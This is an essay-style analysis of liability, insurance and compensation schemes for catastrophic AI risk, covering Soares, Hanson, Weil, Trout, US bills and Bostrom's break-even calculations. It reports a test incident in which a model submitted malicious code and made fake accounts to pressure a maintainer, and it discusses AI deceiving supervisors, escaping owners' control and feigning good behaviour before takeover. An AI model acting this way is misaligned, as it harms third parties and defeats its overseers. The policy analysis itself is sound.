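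The safety arguments for AI are also less developed. Häggström sees a similarity between the 1946 report and the one OpenAI published with its model GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it anyway. AI developers have no equivalent of the eight white dwarfs, because their experiment has never occurred in nature. But Ord's formula also applies to arguments that the risk is high. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely if a particular argument for it fails should put the risk near 90%, rather than 100%, if they are 90% sure of the argument, and near 5% if they give it only a 5% chance of being sound.

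A lawsuit against an American AI company would avoid some of Wagner's problems. The company would have no treaty immunity, and a plaintiff could serve it at its headquarters. Warnings from its staff would be better evidence of a credible threat than anything Wagner had. A judge could still call the threat speculative because nobody has measured it, and could add that stopping one company would achieve little while its rivals continued.

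An order against AI companies would be harder to write than one against CERN. A judge could have ordered CERN not to switch on its one machine. AI companies are already running their systems and release new ones every few months, so a judge would have to say which systems are too dangerous to build, and American law does not yet provide a standard for deciding that.

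## Proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk

Some people propose charging AI developers for the danger they create instead of asking a court to stop them. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about AI, described "apocalypse insurance". Under this proposal, a developer that wanted to risk everyone's lives would have to pay every person for that risk straight away.

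Soares starts from ordinary liability insurance. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. None of them could pay for an accident alone, but on average there will be only one accident, so a pool can cover it if each person puts in a tenth of their wealth. Soares considers it a kind of theft to take the same risk without insurance, because the person keeps the profits if all goes well and leaves others to pay for most of the damage if it doesn't.

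People objected that an insurer would sell a policy against the end of the world for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares replied that this is why the money must go to the people at risk, and in advance. The name "insurance" is misleading, because fire insurance moves the cost of a fire from the homeowner to the insurer, whereas people who received Soares's payment would still bear the whole risk. The payment would pay them for bearing it, as under Nozick's rule that people may create a risk if they pay everyone exposed to it.

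Soares wrote mainly for libertarians, who tend to dislike governments shutting down companies. He argues that they should want AI companies to pay for the danger, just as they should want a factory owner to pay for covering the neighbourhood in lead dust. Airlines, too, should in principle owe a tiny sum to the people they fly over. Payment can leave both sides better off if a risk is small and the profit from taking it is large, but Soares doesn't think the risk from AI is small.

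The comparison with theft is questionable, because a person who is put at risk but not harmed still has everything they had before, unlike someone whose car was stolen. The comparison works better if, as McCarthy holds, people have a right not to have others impose risks on them. The developer would then have taken something without paying even if nobody was harmed.

Soares did not offer this as a workable scheme. He left open how to measure the risk, whether to charge on behalf of future people who might never be born, and how far developers could pay with a share of what their AI might earn. He also doubts that the world has the institutions to run one. He instead supports an international halt to AI development, enforced by governments.

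### The total bill

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. If the two companies divided all of it equally among the world's eight billion people, each person would get $12.50 a year. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, that would compensate each person for a yearly risk of death of 1 in 800,000 ($12.50 ÷ $10,000,000).

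The $10 million figure is for Americans. A plausible figure for someone with a tenth of the average American's income is $2.5 million, at which $12.50 compensates for a risk of 1 in 200,000. The table shows what developers would owe everyone alive for larger and smaller risks of extinction.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Total at $10 million a life | Total at $2.5 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $20 billion |
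| 1 in 800,000 | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| 1 in 200,000 | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $2 trillion |
| 0.04% (about 3% by 2100) | $32 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 1% (about 10% over a decade) | $800 trillion | $200 trillion |

Both figures in the bottom row are larger than the world's annual economic output. They may still be too low, because the price of a risk rises faster than the risk, and above some level of risk no amount of money may be enough.

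A company could reduce the charge by making its systems safer, but unless investors would lend enormous sums against future profits, the charge would still amount to a ban until the yearly risk fell to around one in a million. It would work as an ordinary incentive only below that level. Cutting the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would save developers $7.2 trillion at the American value, but they would still owe $800 billion, eight times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

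### Objections to charging in advance

People disagree about which probability to use. This matters less for the largest developers than for everyone else, because even someone who thought the yearly risk was one in a million would want to charge them $80 billion at the American value. A student whose experiment had a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world would owe $80 million, but nobody can tell a chance that small from zero. A legislature could exempt tiny risks, but it would then have to stop companies from dividing a large risk into many exempt ones.

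Soares suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, might supply the probability. An ordinary market can't do this for extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Instead, a pessimist would have to take money now and repay more if the world survives. Leaving aside ordinary interest, someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction within ten years could accept $100 today and promise to repay up to $111 at the end of the decade, because they see only a 90% chance of having to repay it. But lenders would charge extra for the risk that the pessimist spends the money and can't repay it, so the price would combine the risk of default with the risk of extinction.

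Another difficulty is that developers might offer promises instead of money. Suppose a company says it will keep 10% of the wealth that superintelligent AI creates and give humanity the other 90%. When it is charged for the risk it imposes, it offers to raise humanity's share to 91%. If that wealth would be vast, the extra 1% is worth more on paper than any cash payment, but nobody has received anything and the company is as dangerous as before.

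A payment that arrives only if humanity survives still has value, because people could spend money only in that case anyway. But the company is promising wealth it doesn't have, and if it controlled a superintelligent AI, it might be impossible to sue. Soares also asks whether developers may borrow against all the value their AI might create, or only against the part that wouldn't exist without them. If a more careful rival would have built the same system two years later, the hasty company has contributed only two years of benefits, and it can't fairly use the rest to compensate people for the danger.

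Requiring payment in cash or existing shares would remove most of this problem. If a company worth $1 trillion gave the public a tenth of its shares, each person in the world would own stock worth $12.50, which they could sell the same day. But this stricter rule might stop a project that was very likely to do enormous good and had only a small chance of disaster. Whether that expected good already counts as payment is a separate question.

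Libertarians also object that officials would be charging people for harm they had not done, based on a forecast. An official who could set any price for an expected harm could use the power against activities that were merely unpopular. For example, a religious majority might try to charge gay couples for the risk of divine punishment. That charge would rest on a false belief about causation, so the example doesn't count against charging for real dangers. But people also disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, and somebody would have to decide who was right. Courts and regulators routinely settle such disputes about pollution, where they can usually measure something, but they would have much more discretion with AI.

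A charge for expected deaths also wouldn't cover some of the ways AI could go badly for people. AI systems might gradually take over most jobs and outbid humans for land and energy, entirely through legal trades. This wouldn't violate anyone's rights in Nozick's sense, so Soares's argument from theft wouldn't apply, but the result might still be a catastrophe.

### A veto for everyone, or a price set by someone else

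Soares describes the payment as a trade, but either side can refuse a trade, so one person like Sobel's billionaire could stop the whole project. Häggström discusses this problem in terms of informed consent, the rule that doctors must explain a treatment and get the patient's agreement before giving it. A patient who refuses stops only their own treatment, whereas one person's veto of a large engineering project would stop it for everyone. Giving each person such a veto would have prevented much of the technological progress that made the world rich.

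Anything weaker than an individual veto has the opposite fault, because it can impose the risk on people who refuse it. Häggström cites a 2006 paper by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thought it wrong to call such arrangements informed consent because each of them "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Payment has the same problem when an official sets the price. If the official decides that $12.50 is fair and sends it to everyone, the official has made a compulsory purchase on the developer's behalf from anyone who would have asked for $1,000 or refused altogether.

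Governments make compulsory purchases, for example when they take a house to build a railway and pay the owner its market value. The owner can use the money to buy a similar house. People can't buy a replacement for safety from extinction, which makes it harder to say what a fair price is and easier for whoever chooses the price to set it too low.

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard here, but he still wants companies to get collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. That would be much better than leaving the decision to a few executives, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya, who would face the same danger. An election also leaves the outvoted minority exposed to a risk it opposed, so the reason for paying people remains. It would at least let people who bear the risk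 help decide how much developers pay for imposing it.

### Hanson's charge for near misses

Other proposals would charge developers for catastrophic risk only after a *near miss*, an event that resembled the start of a catastrophe but did limited harm or none. The developer would then pay far more than is needed to compensate for the harm the event caused.

The economist Robin Hanson worries less than Soares about AI killing everyone. In *Foom Liability* he looks for a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is high and little harm if it is low. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself, changes its goals and escapes its owners' control before they notice. Hanson argues that many separate things have to go wrong for this to happen. He therefore expects many partial disasters for every complete one, such as cases in which an AI tries to hide its plans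 and fails. If developers must pay heavily for partial disasters, he argues, they will take precautions that also make a complete one less likely.

He would hold developers to *strict liability*, which means that they pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts already apply this standard to people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. Developers would also need insurance, to prove that they could pay. The damages would be

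D = (M + H) × Fᴺ,

where *D* is what the developer owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose *M*, an amount above zero, and *F*, a number above one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owners monitored it negligently;
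- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that didn't belong to its owners.

A real incident shows how this might work. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, a government body, says no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

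Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and *H* is zero. The model was acting as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and used deception, so at least three conditions apply. With three, the damages are $1 million × 3³, or $27 million. A court that also found the monitoring negligent would count four conditions and award $81 million. The other four don't seem to apply. If the code had also done $50 million of damage, the award with four conditions would have been $51 million × 81, or about $4.1 billion.

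The result depends heavily on the choice of *F*, as the table shows for an incident with *M* at $1 million and no harm.

| Conditions met | *F* = 2 | *F* = 3 | *F* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $8 million | $27 million | $1 billion |
| Four | $16 million | $81 million | $10 billion |
| All eight | $256 million | $6.6 billion | $100 trillion |

Hanson's wording leaves some doubt about whether the developer would owe anything here. He proposes extra liability for harms, and counts only the conditions that helped to cause a harm. *M* makes the formula produce a large sum even when the harm is trivial, but a court might still require some harm, such as the hours the maintainer lost.

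The incident also raises a problem with charging for near misses. It happened during a safety test, and people learned about it because the tester published what happened. If a test that goes wrong can cost someone $81 million, companies have a reason to test less, keep testers out and say nothing about what they find. The charge would need to be combined with compulsory testing and reporting, and perhaps a discount for developers who report an incident themselves.

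The law professor Gabriel Weil criticises the formula in Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He says many of the conditions are matters of degree (a system can be partly self-improving, for example) and there is no good reason to give all eight equal weight. Hanson wanted a fixed formula so that judges and juries would have less discretion. Weil thinks they would still have considerable discretion in deciding which conditions applied, as the doubt about negligent monitoring suggests.

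### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's own proposal uses *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he describes an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, for a total of $10 million.

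The system might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do something much worse. Suppose a jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which makes the expected cost $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the plaintiffs, giving each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil would apply this only to risks of harm too large for the developer to pay for afterwards. He told Filan that liability policies seem to cover at most around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. If a company could show that it had $100 billion of insurance, the court would raise the threshold to that amount, and ordinary damages would cover smaller disasters.

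Some injuries reveal more about the danger of catastrophe than others. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil allows for this by giving each plaintiff

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A).

Here *N* is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, which was $2 billion in the example. The first fraction is the plaintiff's share of the ordinary damages. The second is how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe, relative to the average for all the injuries. Weil measures this tie as an elasticity, which is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

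Suppose the system harmed 50 participants by deceiving them, with an elasticity of 1, and the other 50 by misreading a dosage table, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived participant would get $20 million × 1 ÷ 0.6, or about $33.3 million, and each of the others would get about $6.7 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion in total, but it would have much more reason to prevent deception than clerical errors.

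Weil wants juries to judge the risk as a reasonable person in the developer's position should have judged it when the system was trained or deployed. A later injury may help experts decide which dangers to investigate, but it shouldn't change the estimated probability, because the developer couldn't have known about it. He also wants strict liability, and compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous abilities. The insurance is meant to deal with developers who don't believe in the danger, since they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover them before deploying anything.

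An ambiguity in the formula makes a large difference to the award. Weil defines C_T as the harm the developer could have *expected* to cause, but says that estimating it mostly means finding out how much harm the system actually did. Suppose the developer had a 10% chance of causing the injuries in the clinical trial and a 90% chance of injuring nobody. If the court divides by the actual harm of $10 million, the plaintiffs get $2 billion in total, but the developer's expected bill beforehand was only $200 million. To make the expected bill $2 billion, the court has to divide by the expected harm of $1 million, which raises the award to $20 billion.

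That is twice what Weil thinks an insurer would cover. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be, until no company can pay it. Awards for extinction risks reach that point quickly. In Weil's example, the developer of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction would owe a millionth of the value of everything lost. Counting only people alive now, at $10 million a life, that is $80 billion if a near miss is certain to happen, and more if it isn't.

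### Objections to Weil, and who gets the money

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's proposal. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Injuries associated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the connection between those injuries and the risks would be improvised and erratic, and would miss much of what experts know. Finally, the threat of a huge, unpredictable award gives developers such a vague signal about what to fix that they might do better to spend money on lawyers instead.

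Weil accepts much of the legal objection. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks state courts could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that legislators could settle the matter in advance. He answers the objection about estimates by saying that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a system failed. Jurors don't need to be precise, as long as they don't consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is a fair answer for a company that could survive one enormous mistake by a jury, but less so for a small company.

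The objection about finding suitable injuries is harder to answer. Weil agrees that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. But an AI capable of taking over might behave perfectly until it was ready, and then there would be no lawsuit before the takeover. Weil also admits that his proposal can't make a company pay for speeding up its rivals. If Meta published a model, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI then hurried and caused a disaster, nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable.

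Hanson and Weil both want to discourage developers from taking risks, and their proposals should be judged mainly on whether they would do that. The proposals are not good ways to compensate people for exposure. Each injured participant in the clinical trial would get $20 million for a danger that everyone faced equally, and the rest of the world would get nothing. If the court instead divided the $2 billion among all eight billion people, each would get 25 cents.

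Hanson moved slightly in that direction in a note added in 2024, suggesting that much of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. But the $81 million from the testing incident would come to one cent for each person on Earth. And if a dangerous system never had a near miss, people would receive nothing under either proposal, though they would have been in just as much danger.

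### Trout's government insurer

Trout's alternative is to make developers pay before anything goes wrong. Anyone training an AI model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. Governments already back up private insurers against terrorism, and have insured nuclear power stations. Unlike the fee Trout proposes, the American fees for nuclear plants depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't reduce them by running a plant more safely.

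To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of the experts say that a certain disaster is likelier than 1 in 1,000, but the typical prediction was 15%. Those experts score the natural logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, or 0.69. The other 70% gave an answer that people predicted 85% would give, so they score the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 85, or −0.19.

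Each expert does best by answering honestly if most others do, even though nobody can check the answers against events. Honest answers can still be wrong, and experts who all made the same mistake would still score well. Developers also have a reason to report low risks. Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee, but the company could then exaggerate risks to raise its rivals' fees. He would rely on large rewards for honest answers, heavy fines for collusion and a panel made up mostly of independent experts.

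Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, through a scheme that favors projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets (4 × 1,000)² dollars, or $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. Trout chose this scheme because safety research helps every developer, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it.

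For developers, Trout's fee and Soares's payment are much alike. They would owe either one whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the amount would rise with the risk. Both would be impossibly large if they covered the deaths of everyone alive at the usual value placed on a life. They differ in where the money goes. Under Trout's plan, the public gets safer AI, if the research works, and an insurer that can pay claims after a disaster that leaves survivors, but nobody is paid for having been at risk. Trout recognises that a government couldn't pay after extinction either, and says the fee can also be seen as a tax on dangerous activity.

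Weil supports such taxes for carbon dioxide, because every tonne does the same damage, but thinks they suit AI badly. Under a tax on model size, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Trout's survey is meant to avoid this problem, but the fee he recommends still depends on computing power, and his sample survey question specifies the model's size but not its developer.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout instead favours a law that would push the few largest developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer couldn't satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer. The shared insurer would have good reason to inspect its members, because one company's disaster could ruin them all. It could pay for larger accidents than any developer could alone, but it would still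 compensate people only for harm, not for exposure to risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

### The law in December 2026

No American state requires AI developers to pay the public for exposure. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). People injured by an AI system can sue under ordinary law, but like Buckley and the downwinders, they face difficulties in proving fault, injury and cause.

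Several proposals would make such lawsuits easier. Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives announced one of them, the SAFE AI Act, in November 2026. The bill would set safety requirements for advanced models, impose civil penalties for breaking them, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous systems, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors released a draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

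That clause might have helped the software maintainer in the British test if the attack had happened under American law and caused damage, because the maintainer was a third party and presumably nobody at Anthropic intended it. The clause would not help the billions of people whom a model endangers without acting against them. A civil penalty could at least apply before anyone got hurt, but it would punish the company for breaking a rule without compensating the people at risk.

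Other American bills also start from harm. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims when one causes harm, in the summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act, introduced in the Senate in June 2025, would go the other way and give certain developers immunity from civil lawsuits, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. In Europe, lawmakers have renewed calls for rules on AI liability since the withdrawal of a proposed directive on the subject, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

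The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model law for American states that comes closer than the other proposals to treating the risk itself as the problem. It would declare the development, training and release of the most advanced models an "abnormally dangerous activity", like blasting. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. In its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute warns that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb.

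That warning also points to the main weakness of the model law. If no insurer could absorb the damage, the developer probably couldn't pay for it either. And if no catastrophe occurred, the developer would owe nothing under the law for putting everyone else at risk through an abnormally dangerous activity.

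## Bostrom's surgery comparison: whether expected benefits already pay the exposed

Proposals to charge AI developers treat the danger as a harm to the people exposed. Those people also stand to gain from AI, perhaps enormously, and a developer could argue that the expected gain already compensates them. A patient who has a dangerous heart operation pays the surgeon, and nobody thinks the surgeon owes the patient money for the risk.

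In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette because about 170,000 people die every day, everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He models the risks and benefits but doesn't discuss compensation, so the argument that developers owe nothing is an application of his model and not his own conclusion.

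### The break-even risk of 97%

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* approach. This suits a discussion of what developers owe the people they are endangering now. It also makes larger risks look worth taking, because it leaves out everyone whose birth a catastrophe would prevent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more risk.

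The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the worldwide life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

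If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Under the given assumptions, this model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. Bostrom told a reader that it was not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He also says that the paper as a whole doesn't imply support for any particular policy, and that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting approach as correct.

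### Discounting, diminishing returns and safety progress

The 97% figure depends on counting a year of life in the 3020s as much as one in the 2020s. Bostrom also tries discounting the future by 3% a year. A person with a constant yearly chance of death *m* then has a discounted life expectancy of 1/(*m* + 0.03), which is 18.2 years without superintelligence (*m* = 1/40) and 32.6 years with it (*m* = 1/1,400). With this discounting, the launch less than doubles life expectancy, and the break-even risk drops to 44%.

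He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which raises the figure again. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, since few people would risk their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. He raises the total number of discounted years to the power of 0.74, so doubling the total makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable. The table applies these assumptions to the choice between launching now and never launching.

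| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| No adjustments | 97% |
| 3% discount | 44% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 72% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, diminishing returns | 61% |

Critics called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The figure hardly matters once he discounts the future. With a 3% discount rate and no other adjustment, replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the break-even risk only from 44% to 45%.

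A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which raises everyone's chance of surviving the launch by a fortieth, from 80% to 82%. But the average person also has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, so waiting gains almost nothing. If *p* is the starting risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a launch, the best time to wait is

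*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

In this example the best wait before launch, *t*, is about eight months. With all the adjustments in the table's last row, it is 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is 17.9%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 8.4 years and the remaining risk is 20.6%. If safety research halves the risk each year instead, a risk that starts at 50% falls to 4.2% by the best launch date, 3.6 years later. So even the timetable that is best for the average person could expose people to a very large risk, and the question remains whether the benefits compensate them for it.

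### Häggström's reply

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about many things besides the length and quality of their own lives. He expects that if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most people would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

Full compensation in Nozick's sense depends on the victim's own preferences, so a person who wouldn't take the gamble at any odds isn't fully compensated just because a model shows a gain in expected years. A defender of Bostrom's comparison could say that such people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject imposing a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people longer lives.

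He also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. One participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested the effect of this omission by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and everyone would still expect to live another 1,008 years. People with this preference lose more from a risk of extinction than their own years of life, so extra years of life make up for less of their loss.

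### The same risk for a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old

A factory that endangers its neighbours could build them a clinic instead of sending cheques. If they valued the clinic as much as they disliked the danger, it would be hard to deny that the factory had compensated them. Benefits in kind can therefore count as compensation in principle, and an AI developer could offer new medicines in the same way. Whether the medicines are enough depends on who receives them.

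Suppose a 25-year-old can expect another 55 years of life and an 80-year-old another nine. An AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once and a 90% chance of adding five years to each life. The 25-year-old's life expectancy falls from 55 years to 0.9 × 60, or 54. The 80-year-old's rises from nine years to 0.9 × 14, or 12.6. The table shows the highest risk each of them could face without losing life expectancy.

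| If AI succeeds | 25-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Five extra years | 8% | 36% |
| 20 extra years | 27% | 69% |
| 1,400 years left | 96% | 99% |

With five extra years, the 25-year-old is worse off in expectation and still has a claim to compensation. The two people gain 1.3 years on average, but the 80-year-old's gain does not benefit the 25-year-old, so a developer that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that it owed nothing.

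The expected benefit reduces the claim to compensation. If compensation is $10 million multiplied by the risk, the developer would owe the 25-year-old $1 million before counting any benefits. The danger takes 5.5 years off the 25-year-old's life expectancy, and the medicine adds back 4.5. If the developer may deduct the benefit, it owes only for the remaining year, or about $180,000. If success would bring 1,400 years of life, the developer would owe neither of them anything after the deduction, except at extreme levels of risk. The size of the deduction therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what the developer's own product will do.

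Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. He thinks people who say that an 80-year-old has had a full life and gains little from more of it are confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. An 80-year-old might still refuse the gamble for a grandchild's sake, but Bostrom expects such feelings roughly to cancel out, since young people also care about their parents and grandparents.

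### A benefit that arrives only if the catastrophe does not

If a developer offers people longer lives as compensation for the risk, anyone killed when the launch goes wrong will have received nothing, whereas someone paid $10,000 beforehand could at least have spent it.

A defender of Bostrom's surgery comparison can answer that the calculation already allows for the possibility that people die without benefiting, because it multiplies the extra years of life by the chance of success. A patient who dies in surgery also gets no benefit from it, and cash paid in advance would be little comfort if extinction followed a month later.

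The argument that expected benefits already compensate the people exposed is reasonable for extinction, but it works badly for a disaster that leaves survivors. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random. If survivors get 1,400 years of life, each person's life expectancy beforehand is 42 years in both cases. Bostrom replied that the second launch would have very unequal results, which some people think matters in itself, and that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance.

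Still, hardly anyone would say that a 3% chance of a long life had compensated the people who died in the second launch. It would be like telling Endörfer's farmer, who lost an arm, that he had already received his 50 cents. An expected gain can be a good reason to take a gamble without settling what the gambler owes those who lose. If an AI disaster injured a million people, its developer shouldn't be able to defeat their claims by pointing out that they once had a good chance of a cure for ageing.

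### No guarantee of access

In the model, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country, or people who took part in the launch, might benefit more than others, but he doesn't examine that question in the paper.

The chance of getting the treatment greatly affects the break-even risk. Suppose a farmer has only a 10% chance of getting it after a successful launch, and otherwise lives the usual 40 years. Success then brings an average of 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the farmer's break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. It falls to 25% if the chance of treatment is 1%, and to about 3% if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

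The price matters too. If a treatment is worth $100,000 to a patient and the developer charges $95,000 for it, the patient gains only $5,000, so the developer could count only $5,000 as payment for the risk.

A defender would say that medicines usually get cheaper and that superintelligence could make almost everything cheap. That may well be true, and even a one-in-ten chance of treatment is worth a lot if the treatment adds centuries of life. But a developer confident of this could promise everyone free treatment in a binding contract. Until it does, it is asking people to accept a forecast as compensation. Even that promise might be as hard to enforce as a promised share of AI profits.

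The forecast could also be wrong about whether survivors would be glad to be alive. One reader argued that if powerful people controlled the AI, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better. That is somewhat reassuring, but people have dominated others for reasons besides profit. Bostrom's model contains no outcome worse than death, so any real chance of one would reduce the benefit a developer could set against the danger.

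### A safer developer might have delivered it later

A developer can take credit only for benefits that people wouldn't have had without it. Suppose a hasty company launches now with a 10% risk, and a careful rival would have launched two years later with a 5% risk. Success brings 1,400 years of life in either case. The 25-year-old has a 0.2% chance of dying during the two-year wait, and the 80-year-old has a 12% chance.

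| | Hasty company | Careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year-old's life expectancy | 1,260 years | 1,329 years |
| 80-year-old's life expectancy | 1,260 years | 1,172 years |

Both people are far better off with the hasty company than with no superintelligence. Compared with what the rival would have done, though, the hasty company leaves the 25-year-old with 69 fewer years of life and the 80-year-old with 88 more. The younger person is therefore worse off than under the rival, even though the hasty company offers more than a thousand extra years of life compared with no superintelligence.

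The defender answers that about 124 million people would die during those two years of waiting, at 170,000 deaths a day, and that nobody can be sure the careful rival exists or would succeed. This is a good answer for the 80-year-old, but not for the 25-year-old, who would almost certainly live to see the safer launch.

A developer has to measure harms and benefits against the same baseline. If it says that a rival would soon have created the same danger, it must also admit that the rival would soon have produced the same cures.

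Those cures may also be possible without superintelligence. Several readers objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary research is to slow ageing within a few decades. He does consider the case where death rates fall sharply before launch, and agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people alive today. An AI developer could then also claim credit for a smaller share of their longer lives.

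### The patient's consent

A surgeon who operates on someone who has refused wrongs them, even if the operation adds 20 years to their life.

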